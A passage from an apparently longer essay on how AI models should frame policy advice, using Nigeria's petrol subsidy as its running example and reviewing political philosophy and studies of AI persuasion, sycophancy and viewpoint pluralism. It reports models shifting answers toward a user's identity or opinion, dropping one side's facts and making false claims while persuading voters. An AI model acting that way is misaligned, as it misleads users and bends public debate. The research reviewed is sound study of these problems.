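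The approach would change how an assistant argues about petrol more than what it concludes. Many Nigerians see cheap fuel as their share of the country's oil wealth. The imperial judge would tell them they are mistaken and explain public finance. A connected critic would agree that they are owed a share, then ask why a family with three cars should get a bigger one than a family with none. The critic relies on the same fact about who buys petrol as the IMF does, but connects it to a principle that Nigerians hold.

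An assistant can't fully be a connected critic, because it has no fellow citizens and risks nothing by speaking. But Walzer allows that outsiders can get inside a society if they enter imaginatively into its practices. A model trained on Nigerian court judgments, sermons and union communiqués has some material for this, while one whose training data on Nigeria comes mainly from IMF reports and the foreign press is much closer to the judge.

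### Shared blind spots and absent foreigners

The main objection comes from Amartya Sen, who distinguishes two kinds of fairness. Closed impartiality is fairness among the members of a group. In Rawls's theory of justice, for example, members imagine agreeing on rules for their society without knowing what place they will hold in it. Open impartiality also considers the views of people outside the group, as in Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator who looks on from a distance. A closed procedure can be fair to every member and still go wrong, because it leaves the members' shared prejudices in place and ignores the views of outsiders, even those whom the decision harms.

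Sen (1992), in *Objectivity and Position*, explains how a whole group can share a mistake without anyone being irrational. The moon looks small from the earth, and anyone standing in the same place would confirm it. Sen calls this positional objectivity. Because every observation is made from some position, people can learn the moon's real size only by combining observations from several positions and judging which deserve most weight. He calls the result trans-positional objectivity.

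Sen's main evidence comes from India. In the state of Kerala, life expectancy was above 70 when the national average was 57, yet its residents reported far more illness than other Indians. People in the United States reported even more. People in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh reported very little illness and died at very high rates. Sen attributes the pattern to schooling and medical care, which keep people healthier and teach them to notice when they are ill. A health ministry that allocated doctors by reported illness would send them to Kerala.

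The same thing happened with inequality between men and women. In surveys, rural Indian women showed little sense that they were worse off than men, although they had higher mortality, lower literacy and more disease linked to poor nutrition. In a study of Bengal in 1944, just after a famine, widows hardly ever reported indifferent health, while many widowers did. Some people took such answers as proof that rural India had no real inequality between the sexes. Sen thought the women's acceptance helped keep the inequality going.

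Foreigners are missing from a national debate simply because they have no vote. Before 2023, traders smuggled subsidised Nigerian petrol into neighbouring Benin, where roadside sellers supplied much of the country's fuel. The sellers' prices jumped when Nigeria ended the subsidy. Beninese motorists have an interest in what Nigeria does next, but no Nigerian candidate needs their support. The problem is more serious with migration, carbon emissions and war, where foreigners may suffer most of the harm.

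Defenders of the domestic debate can answer the point about blind spots fairly well. Sen himself says that living in a society that reserves skilled jobs for men doesn't force anyone to believe that women lack the skills, and that critics of this belief can come from inside the society. His own argument is an example, since he is Indian and found the problem by comparing Indian death rates with Indian survey answers. Indian public life therefore contained the statistics and the people who could expose the blind spot in the survey answers. An assistant that follows a country's debate properly would include such dissenters and their evidence.

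Philosophers have also questioned how different the two kinds of impartiality are. *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) argues that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for outsiders' views. Others doubt that Smith's spectator is much of an outsider, since people learn from their own society what such a spectator would approve of. International experts' views are also shaped by where they work, so an economist who has spent thirty years at a lender sees some things clearly and misses others.

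The reply is weaker when a policy affects foreigners. Voters may know that a policy hurts people across the border and not care, and criticism from within the country may not change their minds. But an assistant can report the harm without giving foreigners a say in the decision. When it explains what restoring the subsidy would do, it can mention the effect on Benin even if no Nigerian politician has.

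### Three meanings of "domestic debate"

The "domestic debate" could mean the positions of the political parties, public opinion, or the views of specialists who work on the country from inside it. These often differ, so an assistant has to know which it is following. Social Security, the US public pension, is an example. Rawls listed reforms he considered sensible: slower growth in benefits, a gradually higher retirement age, limits on expensive care in the last days of life, and higher taxes soon instead of much higher ones later. Many American budget specialists still recommend some mixture of these, apart from the limits on care, which concern medical spending. But in the 2024 presidential campaign, both Donald Trump and Kamala Harris promised to protect benefits from cuts, and in a Pew Research Center survey that year, about four in five Americans opposed any reduction in benefits.

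| Meaning | Advice on US Social Security | Advice on Nigerian petrol in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Don't cut benefits | Government: keep the subsidy ended; main challengers: restore it |
| Public | Don't cut benefits | Restore the subsidy |
| Local specialists | Combine slower benefit growth, later retirement and higher taxes | Ending it was defensible; spend the savings better |

The last entry for Nigeria is the least certain because it rests on journalists' interviews with only two economists. Even so, the table shows a problem with the case for following the domestic debate, because its three arguments favour different groups. If the reason for listening is that citizens are entitled to decide, public opinion matters most, and parties also matter because people elect them. If the reason is local knowledge, specialists matter most, though Walzer's foreign-trained judge is a reason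 not to assume that everyone born in a country speaks from inside it. If the reason is that advice should be usable, parties matter most because they decide what reaches a vote.

The parties' positions are also the least stable guide. In Nigeria, nearly every candidate wanted to end the subsidy in 2023, but by late 2026 the main challengers wanted it back. In the United States, cuts to Social Security looked politically hopeless until 1983, when the pension fund was months from running out. Congress then agreed to raise the retirement age from 65 to 67 over several decades and to bring forward tax rises. A few years earlier, an assistant that mentioned only the options politicians were openly discussing would have left out the reform that passed.

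Rawls thought the sensible reforms had no chance in 1997, and he blamed the political system. He argued that politicians who constantly chase campaign money can't deliberate, and that a cynical, misinformed public won't follow a leader who tries. He valued citizens' reasoning with each other but saw too little of it in his own country, so his views are hard to use in support of having assistants defer to a national debate as it stands.

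Researchers face the same choice when they test models. For example, a Swedish study that compares models' answers with the parties' positions measures how close the models are to only one of the three groups.

### One adviser for millions of citizens

A foreign professor who tells Nigerians what to do about petrol is one voice among many, but a foreign company's AI assistant may give millions of them much the same advice in private, where nobody else can respond to it. Citizens can't vote the company out, and its staff may not know that the advice favours one side.

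A small lean that would hardly matter in one newspaper columnist matters more in an AI model that advises millions of people, because the same error recurs across conversations instead of cancelling out. Suppose that n advisers each make errors of typical size s, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The typical error of their average advice is then s√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With a hundred advisers, the average is off by only a tenth of s if their errors are unrelated, but by about 95 per cent of s if ρ is 0.9. Millions of conversations with one model are close to the second case.

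People discuss politics with AI assistants, especially after political events. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared conversations just before and after the announcement of a US presidential election result. It used the announcement instead of election day because people know the date of the vote in advance but not the result. Politics became more common in conversations with AI after the announcement, including among people outside the United States. Within the country, the result also changed how people used AI for politics, with a large shift in how emotional their political messages were.

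Foreign ownership is only part of the worry, because a domestic company's model could sway a country just as easily. But voters and courts have some power over a domestic company, and its staff are more likely to notice a mistake about their own country.

### Experiments on voters

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) used real elections to test how far a conversation with a model can move someone's politics. In the United States, more than 2,300 people rated their support for Harris or Trump before the 2024 vote. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to chat with a model arguing for one of the two. Vargiu and Nai's commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), describes how each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which was instructed to stay respectful, rely on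 facts and fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences. The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

On a 100-point scale, the model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her, while the model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 2 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who had leaned the other way shifted by about 10 points. These effects are larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

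The models persuaded mainly by offering facts and evidence. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that factual arguments worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities. A model that the researchers barred from using facts became much less persuasive. Some of the factual claims were false, though, and in all three countries the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate ones. A voter in Poland may therefore be convinced by the many details an assistant supplies about Polish politics, without being able to tell which of them are wrong.

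*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of what makes a model persuasive, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Each rated their attitude to a randomly chosen political issue from 0 to 100, talked with a model or read a message it had written, and then rated the issue again. The researchers varied the model, its training, its rhetorical strategy and whether it had personal information about the participant. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27 per cent. Personal information and larger models mattered less. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The developer's training and the hidden system prompt had more influence than tailoring to each user, which is important for the argument from scale because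 a company applies both to everyone at once.

These experiments show what a model can do when someone tells it to campaign. Participants in the election studies knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, so the effect of its unprompted lean is more relevant. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024), 935 registered American voters discussed Trump and Joe Biden with models that nobody had asked to take a side. Biden's lead among the voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

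Later work suggests that a chatbot's effect on people's opinions depends a lot on how it behaves. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) had 83 people discuss a contested topic with one of three chatbots. Fifty-nine per cent of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 33 per cent of those whose chatbot always agreed and 31 per cent of those whose chatbot was balanced. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, and the percentages are rough because each group had fewer than 30 people. It is also hard to know how many would have changed their minds without any chatbot.

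Influence of this kind isn't always harmful. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans talked to a chatbot that represented their own party or the opposing one. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied expectations, either by disagreeing with someone from its own party or by agreeing with someone from the other.

As a rough estimate, suppose that a tenth of voters had one conversation with a campaigning model, that each moved 4 points, and that a third of the shift lasted. Average support across the electorate would move by about 0.13 points out of 100, which would matter only in a very close race. With the 10-point effect found in Canada and Poland, it would move by about 0.33 points. People who consult an assistant every week for years might move further, or might stop being persuaded, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to find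 out.

Even a small effect is a reason for assistants to be careful with recommendations nobody asked for. It is a weaker reason to follow the domestic debate, at least if that means repeating the majority view. A model that told every Nigerian what most Nigerians already think would also influence the election, in favour of whichever candidate agreed with the majority.

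## The case for following the user's framing

A user's purpose determines what counts as a good answer, and often only the user knows that purpose. A union organiser in Nigeria who asks how to get the price of petrol down has already decided that it should come down. If an assistant replies with the IMF's objections to subsidies or with what most Nigerians think, it answers a question she didn't ask. She knows what her members will strike for and whether she needs a leaflet or a negotiating position, and the assistant doesn't.

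Overriding her framing would also be paternalistic, meaning that it would interfere with her choices for her own good. Steering her towards cash payments on the grounds that they would serve her members better treats her as if she hadn't considered them. A foreign company is badly placed to assume that about millions of people. Following each user's goals also makes it less likely that one model will push a whole electorate the same way, though it may push each user further in the direction they were already going.

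The charge of paternalism is strongest where the choice is the user's own. An investor deciding whether to sell naira bonds risks her own money, but a voter who wants the subsidy back is helping to decide for everyone else in Nigeria. Giving people a fact they lack also doesn't override their choice, and it usually helps them make it. The argument therefore supports deferring to a user's goals much more than to the user's beliefs about the world.

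### What advisers owe their clients

Professional advisers have long worked under a similar division of roles. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client sets the objectives of a case, and representing a client doesn't mean endorsing their views. But the lawyer must give candid advice, even when it is unwelcome, and may not knowingly make a false statement to a court.

Britain's Civil Service Code requires officials to serve the elected government whatever their own politics, and forbids them to ignore inconvenient facts when they advise it. If a department's most senior official thinks a minister's spending plan is poor value, the official can ask for a written order, called a "ministerial direction". The policy then goes ahead with the objection on record.

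Consultants have weaker rules. In most countries they need no licence, and their codes of conduct are voluntary. They also depend on the client for the next contract. Critics often complain that companies hire them to endorse decisions management has already made.

A good adviser from any of these professions would help the organiser campaign for cheaper petrol, and would correct any false belief she held about the budget before she went into talks. But an opposing lawyer and a judge scrutinise a lawyer's one-sided case, and a minister hears from colleagues, opponents and newspapers as well as officials. Someone who consults an assistant may consult nobody else, so the assistant has to raise some of the opposing arguments itself. The consultant is probably most like a chatbot, because developers train models towards answers that human raters like, much as consultants who want repeat business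 learn to please their clients.

### Goals, premises, loaded terms and sides

Suppose the organiser writes, "How do we make FG reverse this anti-poor subsidy removal when it hasn't saved Nigeria one kobo?" (A kobo is a hundredth of a naira.) Her framing includes a goal, a factual premise and a loaded term, and it takes a side. An assistant should treat each of these four elements differently.

The user wants to reverse the subsidy's removal, and the assistant can adopt that goal and help her plan. It can still mention that the weak naira probably explains more of the price of petrol than the lost subsidy does. She presumably wants the reversal in order to make petrol cheaper, and a good adviser points out when something else might achieve that.

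The assistant should check the user's premise that removing the subsidy saved nothing. The subsidy cost $9.7 billion in 2022, so ending it almost certainly saved something, and the minister she is meeting will have the government's figure of N15.8 trillion ready. Atiku's question about where the money went is much easier to defend. Correcting her serves her own goal, so she has little reason to resent it.

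"Anti-poor" is a conclusion about the removal. The assistant can leave the word out and describe the effects on rich and poor households, which were more complicated than the word implies. It should comment on the word only if the user's argument depends on it, because few people want to be lectured about their choice of words.

Her use of "we" and "FG" suggests that she is Nigerian and on the unions' side. That is a fair basis for using Nigerian law and prices, but not for guessing her other opinions or leaving out facts that her side dislikes. She may be drafting the union's case while privately thinking that the government was right.

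### How far wording moves an answer

Loaded terms in a question often change a model's recommendation. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They wrote pairs of questions about the same policy, with each question in the vocabulary of a different side. One pair asked whether Britain should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion", or to "the Kiev regime" after "Russia's special military operation".

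The models answered some questions by choosing one of five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They answered others in up to 50 words of their own, which three of the ten models scored on a five-point scale. A higher score always meant more support for the side designated "pro". The gap is the average score under that side's wording minus the average under its opponents' wording. It would be 0 if wording made no difference, and 4 if every answer moved from one end of the scale to the other.

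| Country | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, open text |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| United Kingdom | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| United States | 0.97 | 0.58 |

These figures average all ten models over the six topics that the study covered in every country. Changing the vocabulary moved the typical multiple-choice answer almost a full step (the distance from "neutral" to "agree") and the typical open-text answer a little over half a step. The shifts were nearly the same in all three countries, but all three are rich English-speaking democracies, and the shifts don't show whether the advice suited any of them.

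The models differed far more than the countries did. In multiple choice, the gap ranged from 0.16 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 1.55 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Changing only the wording flipped which side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights, and in 4.2 per cent for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna flipped in 20.9 per cent of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini flipped in less than 1 per cent. The closed models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so their figures may differ in ordinary use.

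Some of this movement may be legitimate, because the terms are not exact synonyms. "Unprovoked" is a claim about the causes of the war, and "regime" is one about the government's legitimacy. An assistant also shouldn't simply look for a word halfway between the two sides, since "invasion" is accurate whatever Moscow calls it. But Britain faces the same decision in both questions, and a user who has picked up one side's vocabulary from the news hasn't given a reason to decide it differently.

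False or disputed premises had larger effects in open text. The researchers asked, for example, "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" and, from the other side, how immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits. The gap between such questions ranged from 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna to 2.21 for Mistral Large. A "how" question invites an explanation, and both claims could be partly true, so a model that explains each isn't necessarily contradicting itself. But it should mention when economists dispute a claim it explains.

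### What the user thinks, and who the user is

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. A user can trigger it by arguing for a position or merely by belonging to a group. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated these two triggers in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 dilemmas about American policy and turned each into a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one item, a city raised its minimum wage, after which low earners' hourly pay rose 20 per cent and 12 per cent of small businesses moved away.

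Thirteen models commented on each item under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a description of the user's political group, with a personal argument for one side, and with both. The descriptions came from the Pew Research Center's nine types of American voter, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three judge models scored every response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the researchers measured how far the description and the argument each moved the score from where it was with no user information.

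All 13 models shifted towards the user's group even when the user had expressed no opinion. Kimi K2.5's shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning groups differed by 15.8 points, while Llama 3.3 70B's differed by only 4.6. When the user stated an opinion but no group, Llama's answers to the two sides were 10.3 points apart, while Kimi moved against the user by 5.2 points. Across the 13 models, those most affected by identity tended to be least affected by opinion (a correlation of −0.76), so a test that uses only one of these signals can miss a sycophantic model.

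When both the user's identity and stated opinion were given, the shift was smaller than the sum of the shifts each produced alone. When the two conflicted, identity sometimes had the larger effect. When a user was described as one of the "Committed Conservatives" but had argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right, following the group's expected opinion rather than the one the user had just given.

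A defender of the user's framing could argue, correctly up to a point, that a conservative and a progressive should get different recommendations because they have different goals. But different goals don't justify leaving out evidence, and no lawyer or civil servant could defend doing so as serving the client. The judges found that responses omitted one side's facts 9 per cent of the time with no user information, 20 per cent with an identity, 28 per cent with an opinion and 39 per cent with both.

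The experiment probably overstates how much a user's identity affects responses in ordinary use. The descriptions included each group's party loyalties, and the prompt specified that the model was writing for this user. The model was also instructed not to mention the user's group, so it couldn't openly say that it was taking the user's side. Human ratings agreed only moderately with the judge models' ratings on 100 responses to users who gave both signals, so the exact ranking of models is less reliable than the overall pattern.

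Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour on Brazilian policy. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, they used one sentence to tell 21 models that the user was on the left or on the right, then asked how far the models agreed with statements about Brazil. Every model shifted its answers towards the user's side. The shifts were largest on the economy and security, and smallest on corruption and democratic institutions.

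Models are more likely to end up agreeing with a user who argues at length than with one who asks for their opinion directly. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user discuss 38 topics, including privatisation, pension reform and a wealth tax, with 13 models in Portuguese. They counted a model as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing both with a user who supported the claim and with one who opposed it. When the user kept asking for the model's opinion, the median model did this on 50 per cent of topics. When the user argued for five turns without asking, the figure was 79 per cent.

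Models needn't be this sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored the user who argued on only 8 per cent of topics, and Kimi K2 did so on 24 per cent. Kimi's low score fits the American result, in which a later Kimi model resisted users' opinions but adapted its answers to their identities.

Soares and colleagues want models to act as "critical facilitators", which clarify what the user wants, separate facts from value judgements and present several well-supported views. Officials have similar duties under the Civil Service Code. Zanoni Dias, one of the researchers, told Agência FAPESP, the news service of a São Paulo research funder, that in the meantime users can ask for a neutral analysis with arguments for and against. This is good advice, but people who hear what they already believe have little reason to follow it.

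### Asking who the advice is for

A human adviser would often begin by asking, "Who are you advising, and to what end?" The question is worth asking only if the answer would change the advice by enough to justify the trouble. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) places this trade-off in a long line of research on systems that weigh the value of information against the user's effort. In its simplest form, the assistant should ask if

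Σ p(u) × [V(best answer for u) − V(default answer for u)] > c

p(u) is the probability that the user is of type u, V is how much an answer is worth to that user, and c is the burden of being asked a question. Suppose the default answer about petrol suits a student but is worth only 20 points out of 100 to an investor, who would get 80 from a forecast. Asking gains 6 points on average if one user in ten is an investor, and 30 if half are. If c is 10 points, asking is worthwhile only when half are investors.

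Asking the user whose vantage point to take makes most sense before long or expensive work, such as a 20-page briefing that could be useless if it took the wrong one. It makes little sense when the user wants to know who buys the most petrol, because that answer is the same for everyone. It also doesn't help with a false premise, which the assistant can check on its own.

Models seem to ask for clarification too rarely. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Some didn't specify a location, such as a question about when a television series began, which has different answers in America and Britain. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the majority of the ambiguous ones. But when answering normally, even the model that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5 per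 cent of them. Models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages, which is a bad sign for assistants that search the web before they answer.

The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and trivia is very different from policy advice. The test also showed why developers can't just tell a model to ask for clarification whenever it suspects ambiguity. Most of the models judged many clear questions to be ambiguous, so they would have constantly asked users unnecessary questions.

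How much a clarifying question burdens the user depends on its form. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains agents to clarify a request before they research it, includes a prompt that allows one short question, with two or three possible answers, about a goal or constraint the user hasn't mentioned. For Nigerian petrol, the assistant could ask whether the user wants policy options, campaign arguments or a forecast. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes another approach, which is to give the possible interpretations with an answer to each. The assistant could add one sentence for investors to a short reply about petrol, which would avoid a round of questions.

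Clarifying questions can also be risky, because asking users who they are invites the information that made the 13 American-policy models shift. It is safer to ask how they will use the answer. If a user needs a memo for the finance ministry, the assistant can work out which laws and costs to cover. From "I'm a Tinubu supporter," it mostly learns what the user would like to hear.

### Guessing where the user is from

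A model may infer who the user is without being asked to. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard survey questions about American politics. When asked who was probably posing the questions, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94 per cent of the time, often because of the multiple-choice format. On highly partisan questions, they picked the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted 75 per cent of the time.

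The models' answers fitted that guess. On the 500 most partisan questions, 70 to 77 per cent of their answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans. The share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the question began "As a conservative Republican". A model's account of its guess may not match what drives its answers, and an ordinary question about petrol would suggest a different sort of person. Even so, a model may still make assumptions about a user who leaves out personal details.

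Language and location are often unreliable signs of a user's nationality, but they seem to reveal it, which makes it especially tempting to guess. People speak Hausa in Niger as well as Nigeria, and Portuguese in Angola as well as Brazil. Many Ukrainians speak Russian. If one of them asks in Russian whether Ukraine should give up territory, an assistant makes two mistakes if it assumes that the user is Russian and therefore holds a Russian's views, and the user may be living through the war. Answers can also change with the prompt's language for reasons unrelated to any guess about the user.

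An assistant that correctly guesses a user's nationality still knows little about the user's opinions. Afrobarometer found that 58 per cent of Nigerians wanted the subsidy back at the expense of other public spending. If an assistant is 90 per cent sure that a user is Nigerian, the chance that it is talking to a Nigerian with that view is 0.9 × 0.58, or about 52 per cent. If it tailored its advice to the "Nigerian view", it would misjudge nearly half of such users.

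Models may be less likely to make this assumption than the results on political identity suggest. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models short user biographies. Calling the user liberal instead of neutral moved answers by up to 0.90 points on a five-point scale, but no racial or ethnic label moved them by more than 0.22 points compared with labeling the user white. Nationality might have a similarly small effect, though the study didn't vary it.

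Someone who asks whether "the government" should cap rents needs an answer about a particular country's housing law. If the assistant refuses to guess which country, it may end up assuming the United States without saying so. It can instead use the user's location or wording to pick the most likely country, and state that assumption briefly so the user can correct it. A student who writes "petrol" and "FG" should get prices in naira and the relevant Nigerian law, but the assistant should not assume his opinion of the petrol subsidy before he gives it.

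## Setting out several perspectives in a balanced way

If an assistant doesn't know what the student in Lagos thinks about petrol, it could tell him the main positions, explain what each depends on, and let him choose. This answer would probably include the vantage point he needs. It would also show him that informed people disagree, which he wouldn't learn from a confident paragraph that happened to follow the IMF. Giving arguments instead of a verdict is also less likely to push a whole electorate the same way.

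The hard part is deciding which positions to include, how much space to give each and who judges whether the result is balanced.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to represent people who disagree. The first is Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model includes every reasonable answer in its response. Asked about Nigeria's petrol subsidy, it would cover restoring the subsidy, leaving it abolished and supporting only Nigerian refineries.

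Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Agreement alone can let in false answers. For example, many people might agree that ending the subsidy saved Nigeria nothing, which is almost certainly false. The definition therefore needs a further filter, which Sorensen and colleagues allow for, but they don't specify how it should work.

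Steerable pluralism means a model faithfully takes on a perspective when somebody asks it to. A union organiser could ask for the unions' best case and then for the finance ministry's reply. The risk is stereotyping, especially if the request is as broad as "answer like a Nigerian".

Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

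Here x is the question, y is an answer and g is the population. P_M is how often the model gives that answer, and P_H is how often people in the population do. If the model matched Afrobarometer's poll of Nigerians, about 58 per cent of its answers would favour restoring the subsidy at the expense of other spending, and 35 per cent would oppose it. This is useful for simulating a survey, but a user seeking advice would get one view at random without hearing the others.

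Overton pluralism is therefore the natural default for policy advice, and steerability is useful once a user asks for a particular side. But neither term specifies whose views the model should represent. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat that as a separate choice and use an example to show why it matters. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 80 per cent of one but only 20 per cent of the other prefer option A. A model that swapped the two groups' preferences would still match the overall 50–50 split. A model could likewise match Nigerian opinion on average while misrepresenting both car owners and bus passengers.

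Wu and Bodhwani reviewed research available up to 14 October 2026. Four of the works that met their criteria dealt with Overton pluralism, and all four used a single overall population. None compared countries or told the model which country's views to cover. So there is little direct evidence on whether a model that covers the American debate fairly well would do the same for the Nigerian one.

### How much of a debate models cover

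The training that turns a language model into an assistant already moves it some way towards Overton pluralism. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, this training leads to longer answers, which combine information that the original model would have spread over several answers.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much of a debate such answers cover. They recruited a US-representative sample of 1,208 people and gave each three questions from a set of 60. Fifteen of the 60 were political, on topics such as tariffs and gun control, and the rest were about values in everyday life. Participants wrote down their view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their perspective.

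The researchers used the votes to group people into viewpoints. The groups seem meaningful, since participants approved of 85 per cent of the statements from their own group and 49 per cent of those from other groups. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4. The score for one question is then

coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ all viewpoints found

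and a model's overall score is its average coverage across the questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, which gives it a score of 0.33. Those two viewpoints had the support of about 66 per cent of participants, so its weighted score was 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

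Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42 out of 1. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. On tariffs, the question closest to petrol subsidies, participants held 11 distinct viewpoints, and no model covered more than three.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also scored three newer models on the political questions, using another model to predict how people would rate the answers. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all 11 models. For the original eight, the predicted ranking was much the same as the ranking from people's ratings, but the predicted score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.10 too high. All these models are at least a year old, so current ones may do better.

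An answer can score low without being one-sided, because people who hold a view have to feel that the answer mostly represents it. An answer that gives four positions equal space may fall short with all four groups. In the weighted version, a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models. People in a separate study also tended to see models with higher coverage as more politically slanted. Better coverage may therefore not make an assistant look more neutral, although that comparison covers only seven models.

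Models also seem to include fewer perspectives when the prompt reveals the user's belief. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found this in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* by splitting the comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads into single claims and counting how many of them a model's answer included. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and the test mostly counts a rare opinion the same as a popular one, but neither problem easily explains the drop. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes how a model that agrees with everyone shows each user only their own view, even though its answers taken together contain every view.

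*PERSPECTRA*, a benchmark built from arguments on 100 controversial topics, found that models tended to overcount the distinct opinions in a text. An assistant that makes this mistake may present three versions of one position as a balanced set of views.

Developers could probably improve coverage. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to give several perspectives. An earlier method needed a group of models that represented different communities and another model to merge their answers.

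### Maximum equal approval

An answer can mention every position and still treat one unfairly, for example by mocking it. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a stricter test called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on every side.

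For a question x with two sides, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval that each side gives to answer y. The best answer solves this problem:

maximise a over all possible answers y, subject to s₁(x, y) = s₂(x, y) = a

Both parts are necessary. Gibberish would satisfy the requirement of equal approval, because both sides would reject it. Maximising approval alone could favour an answer that delights the larger side and insults the smaller one.

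Researchers can test only a few answers to each question, and usually none of them gets exactly equal approval from both sides. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, therefore start by discarding any answer if another does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. From these, they choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval, |s₁ − s₂|.

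They tested the idea on 20 disputed American policy issues, including abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. They took ten questions on each issue from Reddit, some neutral and some angry, and collected eight answers to each question. Five were ordinary answers, each from a different model. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three. One argued for one side, one for the other, and one gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs. The 7,434 American participants stated their own positions, then rated answers without knowing which model had written them. The table shows average approval, measured by agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

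| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 per cent of the issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than 15 per cent. Approval of Grok's ordinary answers was just as even between the two sides, but lower. Each side's approval of the balanced answer was only slightly lower than its approval of an answer arguing its own case, a drop of less than 10 per cent. The drop was larger on some issues, reaching 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion. All types of answer got lower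 approval when the question was politically charged.

This is the best evidence that an answer setting out several perspectives can satisfy people who disagree, though their approval was lukewarm. The participants were also judging answers to other people's questions, not trying to decide anything themselves. They rated an answer that argued only their own side about as fair as the balanced one, so a developer would learn very little from asking only one side whether an answer was fair.

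Stray and colleagues tested only Americans, and to apply the method to Nigeria, someone would have to choose the sides. They could be Nigerians who want the subsidy back and those who don't. Equal approval would then give the smaller group as much influence over the answer as the larger one. The IMF's economists would have no influence unless somebody made them a side.

### Due weight, and acceptance among whom

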